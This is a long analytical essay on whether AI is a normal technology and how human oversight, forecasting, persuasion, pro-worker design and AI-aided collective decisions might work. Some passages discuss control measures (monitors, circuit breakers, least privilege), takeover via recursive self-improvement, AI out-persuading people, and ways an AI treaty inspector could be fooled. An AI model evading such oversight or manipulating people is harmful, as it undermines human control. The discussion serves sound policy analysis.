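Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without approving its every action. They think requiring such approval usually fails, because the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor who skips this step. They prefer methods from other kinds of engineering. An auditor can test a system before a firm uses it, a monitor can alert a person when something unusual happens, and a circuit breaker can stop the system when it crosses a limit. Under the rule of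 "least privilege", each program gets access only to what its task requires, so an agent that books travel couldn't read payroll records.

### Work as supervision

They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this sort of control and of specification, or working out exactly what the AI should do. Anyone who has hired outsiders to write software knows how hard it is to say precisely what one wants. Factory work changed in a similar way. People once did most of the physical labour, and now many of them program robots, watch assembly lines and check quality. Truck drivers also inspect the truck, secure the load and deal with customers, and much of that will be harder to automate than driving on the motorway.

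Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This is plausible where the firm bears the consequences of those mistakes, but less so where other people do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case in which the market failed and regulators were slow to act.

Their forecast also concerns the share of human work that goes into controlling AI, not how much human work there will be. If one person can supervise 50 agents, the number of jobs might fall even as nearly every remaining job involved supervision. Watching machines do a task is also a fairly weak form of augmentation, because the supervisor may control the work without thinking any better than before.

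### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

The case for human control is easier to make if AI can't greatly outdo people who have good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor make a testable prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They expect this to hold particularly for teams of people, and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

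Their reason is that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence removes. A common way of scoring forecasts, the Brier score, shows how this works. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, an event has probability p, and she gives it probability q. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, her expected penalty is

E[(q − x)²] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

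If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster expects a squared-error penalty of 0.21. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects 0.22, only 0.01 more. If trained people are already this close to the limit, AI can't beat their forecasts by much.

But p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose an AI reads an obscure document that justifies raising its forecast to 95%. Its expected penalty falls to about 0.05, while a person who still says 60% has an expected penalty of 0.17. The AI could therefore clearly outperform the person by reading more, even if it weighed the evidence no better. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that better data lowers the limit, but they think trained teams with simple tools can get nearly all the benefit.

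The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI models, and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had matched "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

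The Cup result doesn't meet the essay's conditions. The competition covers many kinds of events, some geopolitical, and ranks entrants individually, while the prediction puts most weight on teams. The ranking also doesn't show whether the winner was meaningfully better. Luck matters a good deal over roughly 50 questions, and when many AI systems enter, one of them has a good chance of being lucky. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from before the final result, notes that the AI that came third in the spring had dropped to fortieth partway through the summer.

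The July finding is closer to a fair test, and so far it is compatible with the prediction, because it shows AI matching people rather than outperforming them. The trend is less favourable to the prediction. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best specialised systems scored about 31 points on Metaculus's scale in July, against 36 for the professionals, and that AI gains 0.9 points a month. At that rate the gap would close in under six months. The blogger generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but has found no decisive refutation of this prediction, and expects one or two more years of results to settle it.

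Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) gives a forecaster's view of where the gains come from. He works with an AI forecasting firm, though a year earlier he thought language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now says AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, the firm's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still compares the tournament wins to exhibition matches, and says AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident.

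A later post, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says AI is as good as or better than the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The blogger is less sure about conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at these, and the experts the blogger consulted thought it still trailed the top superforecasters.

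Whether the prediction holds may depend on what counts as "simple automated tools". A team that can consult the best AI forecaster can always tie with it by copying its answer. If that counts as people keeping up, the prediction can hardly fail, but its success would be little evidence of human skill. A program that reads hundreds of sources and sends out its own automated research assistants isn't simple in any ordinary sense, so a fair test would have to exclude it.

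### Can AI out-persuade them?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They deliberately specified self-interest because earlier tests had asked people whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any pressure, so success in such a test doesn't show that AI could talk someone into something dangerous.

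Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours, with cash bonuses of £1,000 at stake.

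These results clearly meet the condition about trained people, but not the one about self-interest, because changing someone's mind about an issue is different from getting her to act against her own interests. A proper test would require trying to persuade people to make choices that harm them. Few ethics committees would allow that, so the prediction may go untested for a long time.

The reason for the AI's advantage is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor than the result itself. The researchers let some experts practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments. The AI still won, but the coached experts could tie with it when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. It seems to have won mainly by supplying more information faster. The tie under equal limits could be taken as support for the essay, but outside the laboratory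 nobody slows the AI down, and Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed is irrelevant in most areas of work. Speed apparently matters in text conversations and, by the forecaster's account, in forecasting too.

### Is "normal" the right word?

Some critics accept most of the forecast but object to calling AI normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but says the more important question is whether AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* argues that when machines replaced muscle, people could still work with their brains, but it isn't clear what they would move on to if machines replaced those too, even gradually.

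Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that they never meant "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had conveyed their disagreement with believers in superintelligence. Their core claim is that an AI's abilities affect society through a long chain of causes, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Their reply answers the complaint about the word, but it leaves open the critics' question about what people would do if AI eventually replaced most human thinking, because the chain would be just as long in that case.

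Another objection concerns a hypothetical chief executive who asks an AI which of two factories to close. Over several years, she finds that overruling it loses money, so she stops doing it. She can still reject its advice, and the system passes every audit, but it would be odd to call it a normal tool when the head of the company defers to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that badly controlled AI is bad for business doesn't help here, because she defers to the AI for being reliable. Their best reply is that few decisions resemble chess. The forecasting results therefore matter for control too, because closing a factory is largely a bet on what will happen afterwards. The cofounder of the forecasting firm Mantic says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that customers already use its AI when making trading decisions.

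The most sweeping challenge comes from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, in the same month as the essay. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. It expects those successors to be so capable that none of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe will matter. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI can't overcome external obstacles, such as the need for real-world data or a regulator's approval, by redesigning itself.

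### Where the authors now stand

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies developed and deployed such systems within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed, which is a clearer test of it than their original essay gave.

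The two sides disagree about whether strong AGI will happen. In the statement, three people who wrote *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long contact with the world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. But Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that people shouldn't give current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including technology companies and government decision-making.

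In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position by separating their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse. They state that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Slow diffusion may therefore protect an accountant's job but not her employer's computers. Their defence against attackers is resilience, a society's capacity to limit and recover from harm.

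Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position on self-improvement less, but this change may matter more. In September 2025, they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they conceded in a footnote that this would make them more likely to be wrong. In a July conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He also said he wasn't losing sleep over it. The following month, he and Kapoor published an essay, which they list in *At a glance*, arguing from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are limited evidence, and the conclusion covers only current agents, so *AI 2027* could still be right.

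## The case that augmentation must be chosen and designed

Slow diffusion would give people time to decide what they want AI to do, but a company could spend that time learning to operate without its staff. Some economists and computer scientists therefore argue that augmentation depends on what researchers build, what firms find profitable and what governments reward, and won't happen by default.

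Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, traces the problem to AI research's old goal of building machines that match people. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine was intelligent by seeing whether people could tell its answers from a human's, and thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs have since pursued that goal. Brynjolfsson, an economist, accepts that such machines could bring soaring productivity and more leisure, but he worries that workers would lose bargaining power. An employer who can replace a worker with a machine has little reason to offer her more money, and workers come to depend on whoever controls the machines. They also lose political power, so they would struggle to win back through taxes what they had lost in wages.

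If AI instead helps people do things they couldn't do before, they can still insist on a share of the proceeds. Brynjolfsson thinks this would also create far more value in the end, because it leads to new products and services. But he says technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate.

He would replace the Turing Test with benchmarks for systems that exceed anything people could do alone. But an AI working by itself could pass such a benchmark, so passing wouldn't necessarily be a sign of augmentation.

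### A job as a set of tasks

Economists often analyse automation by treating production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can perform. Suppose an aircraft part takes five hours of a specialist's time at $60 an hour and five hours of an assistant's at $20 to repair, for a total of $400. If airlines spend $40,000 a month on these repairs, the workshop does 100 a month.

Now suppose an AI system can do four hours of the work on each repair at almost no cost. Wages stay the same, and competition forces the workshop to pass the whole saving on to airlines, which keep spending $40,000 a month.

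| | Cost of a repair | Repairs a month | Specialist hours | Assistant hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $400 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| AI takes four of the assistant's hours | $320 | 125 | 625 | 125 |
| AI takes four of the specialist's hours | $160 | 250 | 250 | 1,250 |

The same AI can therefore raise demand for the specialist by a quarter or cut it in half, depending on which tasks it takes over. Automation reduces the human work each repair needs, but it also makes repairs cheaper, so airlines order more of them and demand rises for the tasks people still do. The price effect can be very large. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* estimates that a minute of electricity for a smartphone costs about 5,000 times less than a minute of work at the median wage. In that minute, the phone can do about 500 billion multiplications that would each take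 a person a minute.

The second effect depends on lower prices bringing in more repairs, which wouldn't happen if airlines had exactly 100 broken parts a month. The specialist would then gain nothing if the AI took over the assistant's work, and her hours would fall from 500 to 100 if it took over her own work instead.

New tasks may also appear. If the AI detected early signs of wear that only specialists could investigate, 300 hours a month of that work would more than make up for the 250 hours they lost in the table's last row.

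In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) say that new tasks have done more than anything else to offset past automation. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But the new work may come long after workers are displaced, or go to other people. The earnings of British weavers fell by two thirds in the early decades of the 19th century, well before railways, offices and new industries raised wages. In the United States after 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more formal education.

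The table also leaves out how people become specialists. American aircraft technicians without a certificate can work under a certified mechanic until they have enough experience to take the exams. If AI takes over most of the assistants' work, today's specialists gain, but fewer people may get the practice needed to replace them.

### A stricter standard than augmentation

Acemoglu and his co-authors call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns high pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. American air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, although both prevent collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while controllers train for years.

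They illustrate the standard with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first uses cameras and sensors to direct the work so closely that anyone who can use a screwdriver can do it. Airlines would have no reason to pay for a mechanic's training. The second recommends tests and repairs, completes the paperwork and sets practice problems, so mechanics can handle harder faults and learn faster. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft.

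Only the third tool passes without qualification, because hardly anyone yet works in spacecraft maintenance who could lose their job to the newcomers. The second helps novices do work that only experienced mechanics could do before, so those mechanics may lose their advantage. The economists call this "expertise-levelling" and consider its effect on workers ambiguous.

They also count tools that simply make people faster as ambiguous. If a tool lets an electrician install 50% more cable but the price per metre halves, her takings fall by a quarter. A technology can therefore augment a worker and still leave her poorer. Of the five kinds of technology they classify, only the kind that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker.

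Some real examples from Acemoglu and colleagues show that the employer's purpose can matter more than the software. Empowerment Companion, an assistant for cleaners developed with a social enterprise that employs disabled people, suggests methods and checks finished work. Amazon's Flex app also directs and monitors low-paid workers, but it is apparently designed for central control. The researchers guess that the two use much the same technology. They admit that employers may eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex, so good design won't be enough if the employer has other aims.

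Their best evidence of a benefit comes from food delivery in China. Drivers had to phone customers to get into buildings, which put drivers with impaired hearing at a disadvantage. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that turned these drivers' text into speech and customers' speech into text. The gap in customer reviews closed, and the drivers then outperformed colleagues without hearing impairments, as their greater experience would suggest. This is clearly augmentation, but it is closer to levelling than to creating a new task, since other drivers now face stronger competition. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, but there are no data on its effect on wages.

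### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and his co-authors think that firms sometimes have an incentive to automate work instead of buying tools like these, even when the tools would make workers more productive. Suppose a firm pays a worker $40 an hour because she knows how to make its most profitable product, though her work would be worth only $25 an hour elsewhere. A machine that does her job for $30 an hour saves the firm $10 an hour. But the firm is spending $30 to free labour worth $25, so the economy is $5 an hour worse off. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite evidence that firms do target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

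Taxes can have a similar effect. The US taxes firms much more heavily for hiring people than for investing in algorithms to automate their work, so a firm may automate a job even when a person would cost less before tax. Developers also have reasons to favour automation. Leading AI companies already know how to build and sell it, and many researchers see their field's highest goal as a machine that surpasses people at everything.

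These are plausible reasons to expect too much automation, but they don't show how large the excess would be. The economists concede that they are relying on anecdotes and that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes into automation.

Their nine proposals include equalising the tax treatment of labour and software, stricter antitrust enforcement and more say for workers. They would start with health care and education, where the government already pays many of the bills. American public insurance programmes covered $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023. These programmes could, for example, pay for treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI tools, which would give the makers of such tools a large market without requiring the government to design any software.

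### Agents that show their work

Changing what firms want to buy won't help much if nobody knows how to build it. Unger and Narayanan argue that collaboration raises technical problems that researchers focused on automation can ignore. They begin with the "black box" agent, which developers judge only by its final output. A lawyer who receives a finished brief from such an agent can accept it, reject it or check it from the beginning, but she can't easily step in at the point where the agent chose the wrong argument.

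A "white box" agent would show users its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate drafts. To build one, developers need records of how people work as well as what they produce. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings might produce another in the same style, but it couldn't show a painter the sketches and revisions that lead to such a painting, because its training data included none. Software is the main exception, since programmers have published huge archives that preserve each change to their code. Law, medicine and many sciences have nothing comparable.

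Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which AI agents produce only finished programs in machine-readable form. Programmers couldn't read or revise these programs, so the agents would replace them instead of amplifying their abilities, as today's agents can. Unger and Narayanan think most other professions are now in roughly that position.

The weakness in this plan is that the same records can train agents to do the whole job. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge this, and note that Meta studies its own employees' work to gather such data. Software is a discouraging precedent, because it has the best records of any profession and agents can now do hours of its work alone. Acemoglu and his co-authors want workers to have legal control over how companies use their expertise, which could make these records harder to collect. The two proposals would be compatible if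 workers could license the records for some uses and refuse others, but companies would have to honour those limits once they had the data.

Slowness is another problem on their list. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes whenever someone asked him a question, people would stop discussing problems with him and just hand him tasks. Agents that take that long to answer likewise encourage users to delegate. Faster agents would let a person change direction during the work, as Licklider hoped. The two problems also interact, since a long record of an agent's reasoning is little use to someone who has no time to read it.

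Unger and Narayanan want change to come from the bottom up, through the market. They report that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. Disappointing results are a good reason to change course now, but that reason would disappear if automation started to work well. A company might then come under pressure to remove people who only slowed it down, as Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* argues. The market would support augmentation in the long run only if people kept adding something customers would pay for.

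### One person's automation is another's augmentation

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) object in *The Turing Transformation* that the distinction between automation and augmentation gives poor guidance, because automating one person's task can augment someone else. In the repair example, when the AI takes over most of the specialist's work, specialists' total pay falls from $30,000 to $15,000 a month, while assistants' total pay rises from $10,000 to $25,000.

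They make the point with a model in which a product requires equal amounts of two tasks. If y₁ and y₂ are the amounts done, output is

Y = min(y₁, y₂)

so extra work on one task is useless without more of the other. Only specialists can do the first task well, but anyone can do the second. Each worker has two hours, and a specialist who spends one on each task makes one unit. Once AI can do the first task, everybody can work on the second. Total pay in the industry then becomes

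2α(1 − β)(1 − c)

where α is the number of available workers per specialist (counting the specialist), β is the productivity lost by splitting the two tasks, and c is the cost of the AI. With α = 5, β = 0.2 and c = 0.5, pay comes to 4 units per specialist, compared with at most 1 before. But if specialists are the only workers, as in an earlier model of Acemoglu's, α is 1 and pay comes to 0.8, so they may lose. The crucial question is how many other people are able to do the work that remains.

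The formula overstates the gain because it counts only pay in that industry, and the four other workers were presumably earning something already. If each could make 0.7 units elsewhere in the same two hours, the five workers together earned up to 3.8 units before the AI and earn 4 after it. Their total pay is still higher and more equally divided, but the increase is far less than fourfold.

London taxi drivers are their main example. Most studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps automated this skill, the drivers' most valuable, and gave the same ability to anyone with a phone, which helped Uber open the work to huge numbers of people who lacked it. In the United States, according to the notes to Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell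 from 67% of the economy-wide average to 55%. (The main text puts the rise in employment at around 60%, but these counts imply 170%.) The drivers' combined earnings therefore more than doubled relative to the average wage.

Acemoglu and his co-authors accept that ride-hailing helped customers and created opportunities for many workers, but they don't call it pro-worker because it made drivers' knowledge less valuable, reduced their pay, and left them with a task that driverless taxis may now take over. This is a good reply to the taxi example. A driver who relies on an app has no scarce skill to offer when the car can drive itself, so levelling may be only a step towards full automation.

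Gans, one of the objectors, returned to the argument in 2026 in *WTF is pro-Worker AI*. He finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and expanding workers' capabilities makes it less scarce. He points out that education has the same effect. Literacy stopped earning a premium once everyone could read, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers.

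The comparison with education is a good argument against the label "pro-worker", but some tools differ from teaching. A pupil keeps what she learned and can take it to another employer, whereas a driver who follows an app may know no more streets than when she started. The imaginary assistant for mechanics is closer to a school because it also trains its users.

Gans's more serious complaint is that economists should identify what the market fails to price before recommending a remedy, as they did with pollution. The examples of the overpaid worker and the tax code meet that demand fairly well. Others among the nine proposals don't, and some could hurt workers whose expertise is now scarce. For example, relaxing licensing rules so that nurses can do more of doctors' work is probably good for patients but could hurt doctors, who are also workers. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public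 Policy* (2026) draws on Gans to argue that governments can't steer technology this precisely, because its effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs.

The objection also limits what we can learn from how people use AI. Wharton Neuroscience's *Artificial Intelligence Mirrors Natural Intelligence* describes Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report, published in January 2026, which analysed over a million conversations with the company's model Claude. Conversations can show whether someone hands over a task or works through it with the AI, but not what happens to demand for her work. In the repair example, an assistant who hands an entire diagnosis to AI has automated it, yet assistants as a group gain 750 hours a month.

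Job counts are more direct evidence, but they are mixed. Employment of professional translators in the United States has declined modestly as AI translation has improved. Data science, which official statisticians didn't recognise as an occupation until 2018, employed 246,000 Americans in 2024 at a median salary of $113,000. But data science grew because large datasets spread, so it is better evidence that digital technology can create expert work than that language models will.

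### If imagination isn't safe

Most of these proposals assume that people will still be better suited to some valuable work. Acemoglu and colleagues expect this to be work that requires judgment. They argue that a machine acting alone has to be nearly flawless, while a collaborator can be useful even if it is far from flawless, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. In his July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan similarly advised people to develop agency, taste and judgment to complement AI.

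The economist Dani Rodrik used to take comfort in a similar division of labour, with AI executing and people imagining. He gives up that view in *The Five Stages of AI Grief* (2026), an essay published by Social Europe. His chatbot kept suggesting better ways to frame his questions and connections with his other work. He then asked it to advise a US president on a shortage of home care workers. It produced a detailed, costed memo on grants, pay and visas, and added a political strategy he hadn't requested. When he asked for less conventional ideas, it proposed a national corps of young carers and the conversion of empty offices and shopping centres into "care districts". It also turned one of his manuscripts into a comedy routine that made him laugh out loud.

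Rodrik alone ran these experiments and judged the results. Nobody has tried the care districts, and a persuasive memo can still contain bad policy. He also chose the problem and asked for the unconventional ideas, so an optimist could call the exercise augmentation. But the experiments are a problem for anyone who bases the case for augmentation on a list of things AI can't do, because that list may keep getting shorter.

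Rodrik concludes that people should restrain their use of AI. He compares it to performance-enhancing drugs, which help at first and do harm later, and he fears that people will lose the understanding that comes from doing intellectual work themselves. This is a different argument for augmentation, in which people keep some tasks because doing them is good for them, even if AI could do them equally well. The argument would still hold if AI improved, but it has a drawback that the others try to avoid. If the machine's plan for home care were better, elderly people would get worse care because an economist chose to write his own.

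More capable AI could also weaken the economic case for steering. *Steering Technological Progress*, a theoretical paper published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, finds that guiding innovation towards workers is more desirable where social safety nets are less efficient. The case for steering gets stronger as technology devalues labour, but only up to a critical threshold. Acemoglu and his co-authors doubt that AI is close to making human expertise superfluous, though they can't rule it out. They would prepare for several possible futures, because if a society stopped investing in workers' skills and then found it still needed them, it would have few experts left to augment.

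## The case that AI advice can improve collective decisions

Some people who want to steer AI care less about jobs than about society's collective decisions. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls rapid AI progress the world's greatest driver of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. It argues that AI could also help people manage that risk. Accepting this argument therefore means accepting a danger that Andreessen mostly dismisses.

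Forethought wants three sorts of tools. Forecasting systems and fact-checkers would help people see problems coming. Negotiation tools and treaty monitors would help people with different interests agree on what to do. The third sort would address specific dangers, for example by screening out attempts to make a pandemic virus or by automating research into AI safety. Much of this last group is automation, while the forecasting and negotiation tools mostly help people make decisions.

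Lukas Finnveden expects better advice to matter a great deal, and he explains why in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). ("AI for epistemics" means using AI to help people find out what is true.) Hardly anyone powerful wants AI to take over or humanity to die out, so he thinks most of the risk of either comes from "unforced errors" by people who misjudge the danger. He says his estimate of the probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if he expected people to hold reasonable beliefs about it.

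That is one person's guess, and it assumes that people who understood the danger would act differently. Two companies might both understand the danger and still carry on because each expects the other to. Forecasts alone wouldn't help them much, so Forethought also wants tools for reaching agreements.

### Getting the tools before the danger

Forethought agrees that companies will often build these tools anyway because they are useful, and doubts that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades. The gain might be a few weeks or months for obviously profitable products, and many months or even years for tools that are less profitable or harder to imagine. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months could determine whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it is meant for.

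To see how much a few months might be worth, suppose a tool would normally arrive at some point between 24 months before a dangerous capability and 24 months after it, with every date equally likely. Bringing it forward by six months makes the difference only if it would otherwise have been up to six months late. The chance of that is

6 / 48 = 12.5%

If a company would have brought the tool forward by four of those months anyway, the extra effort gains only two, and the chance falls to about 4%. If leaders would also use the tool only half the time, it falls to 2%. A 2% chance might still be worth the effort if the harm is catastrophic. But the calculation depends heavily on the range of dates. If the tool could come ten years early or ten years late, six months would make the difference only 2.5% of the time, even with no competing company and leaders who always used the tool.

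The effort should therefore go to tools whose development people can speed up and that nobody else would build soon. Finnveden adds that the work should last. He would avoid programming human expertise into a system by hand, because systems that use more computing power tend to overtake it. He would also leave better general-purpose agents to the companies already competing to build them. He would rather have AI write forecasting questions and later check the answers, which would supply a huge amount of material for training and testing.

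He also wants models trained only on old data. Researchers could ask such a model about events that have since happened, and learn which ways of reasoning work over long periods without waiting years for results. Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult, because websites often revise old articles in ways that reveal what happened next.

Forethought suggests other ways to speed up the development and use of helpful AI tools, such as collecting records of past decision-making mistakes, making the tools easier to use, and persuading companies to reserve computing power for them. One attraction of this work is that a group can usually build a useful tool without asking anyone, while delaying a harmful one may take broad agreement. Forethought thinks perhaps 30% of the people working on existential risk should focus on this work.

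A later essay, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, changes the argument somewhat. As AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly, so building them will eventually stop being the hard part. A head start would then be worth less for software, but might be worth more for things that take calendar time, such as a forecasting record that officials have watched for five years.

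### An inspector that can keep a secret

Treaty monitoring is a good example because it needs both information and agreement. Two governments might each be willing to limit their largest AI training runs if they could be sure the other was doing the same. But neither would let human inspectors into its data centres, because they would see military and commercial secrets there. Forethought suggests using AI systems as arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak. Engineers from both countries might first examine the AI, then let it read the records inside a sealed building, allow it to report only whether it found a breach, and erase it afterwards.

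Suppose one government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. The inspector catches 90% of cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of honest governments. After a clean report, the chance of cheating is

P(cheating | clean report) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

A government that would abandon the agreement if it thought the chance of cheating was above 5% can now stay in. If the inspector raises an alarm, the chance of cheating is only 50%, because false alarms about honest governments are as common as true alarms about cheats. An official who hears "90% accurate" and concludes that the rival is almost certainly guilty could wreck an agreement that was working. The sensible response to an alarm is to ask for an explanation or a second inspection, so the government still needs people who can interpret the machine's reports.

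The rival may also learn to fool the inspector. If the rival's engineers examined it to make sure it was trustworthy, they had a chance to find out what it misses. And no inspector can report on a data centre that nobody has told it about.

Forethought raises the possibility that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty provisions as well as monitor them. The governments would then be handing over a decision on which the AI had previously only advised them. With the error rates in this example, half of the inspector's punishments would fall on an honest government.

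### Building defences first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a broader version of the timing argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after a manifesto by Andreessen. Buterin agrees that technology has brought huge benefits and that even a decade's delay is very harmful. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that AI calls for unusual care because it is a new type of mind that could overtake our own. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it, and he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead automatically to the right technologies.

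He calls his programme "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He argues that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and should prefer ones that don't need a powerful central authority. He compares such technologies to the mountains of Switzerland, which made the country hard to invade and so helped it survive while leaving much of the power to its cantons.

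Much of this concerns vaccines, clean indoor air and secure computers, but Buterin also wants to defend people's ability to work out what is true. He likes Community Notes, which attaches corrections to misleading posts on the social network X. It favours notes that people across the political spectrum approve of over notes that are merely popular. He also likes prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as rough probabilities. In his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he adds pol.is, an online tool for finding where members of a large group agree. He would rather give people tools they can all use than rely on a censor, because people who disagree about who is spreading falsehoods are unlikely to agree on one.

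In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) says that Buterin doesn't explain what would make markets pay for defensive technology. The difficulty is real, since a shop that filters its air also protects its customers' families, who pay it nothing. Buterin partly answers this in his follow-up. The law could make the owner of equipment liable if an AI hijacked it to do catastrophic harm, which would give many firms a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

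Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people who work on AI safety. They told him his plan would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but human-level AI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later. If so, people would have to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up the useful kind.

Buterin now accepts that they might. If liability turned out to be too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could be made to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. Each permit would cover every chip in the world or none. He adds in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

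Buterin's position is therefore closer to some pessimists' views than the word "acceleration" suggests. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. That delay would also give people years to build the defences Buterin wants. He applies the comparison claim more selectively, because he thinks forgoing some kinds of AI would be dangerous but so would hurrying others.

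Buterin also wants people to stay closely involved in what AI does. At present, he would rather build tools than highly autonomous agents, and he describes the aim as "mecha suits for the human mind". ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reports that in February 2026, when a developer described creating an autonomous agent, Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI.

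### Two early experiments

There is some experimental evidence that AI advice improves people's forecasts. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues recruited members of the public online in November 2023 and asked them to predict six numbers for the end of December. These included the value of an American transport share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean, and the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

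The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three AI assistants. Two used GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time. One of these was instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and the other was instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to make forecasts. The final analysis covered 991 people. To make the questions comparable, the researchers divided the errors on each question by the spread of errors in the control group.

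| Assistant | Average error on six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to reason well | 0.68 | 0.40 |
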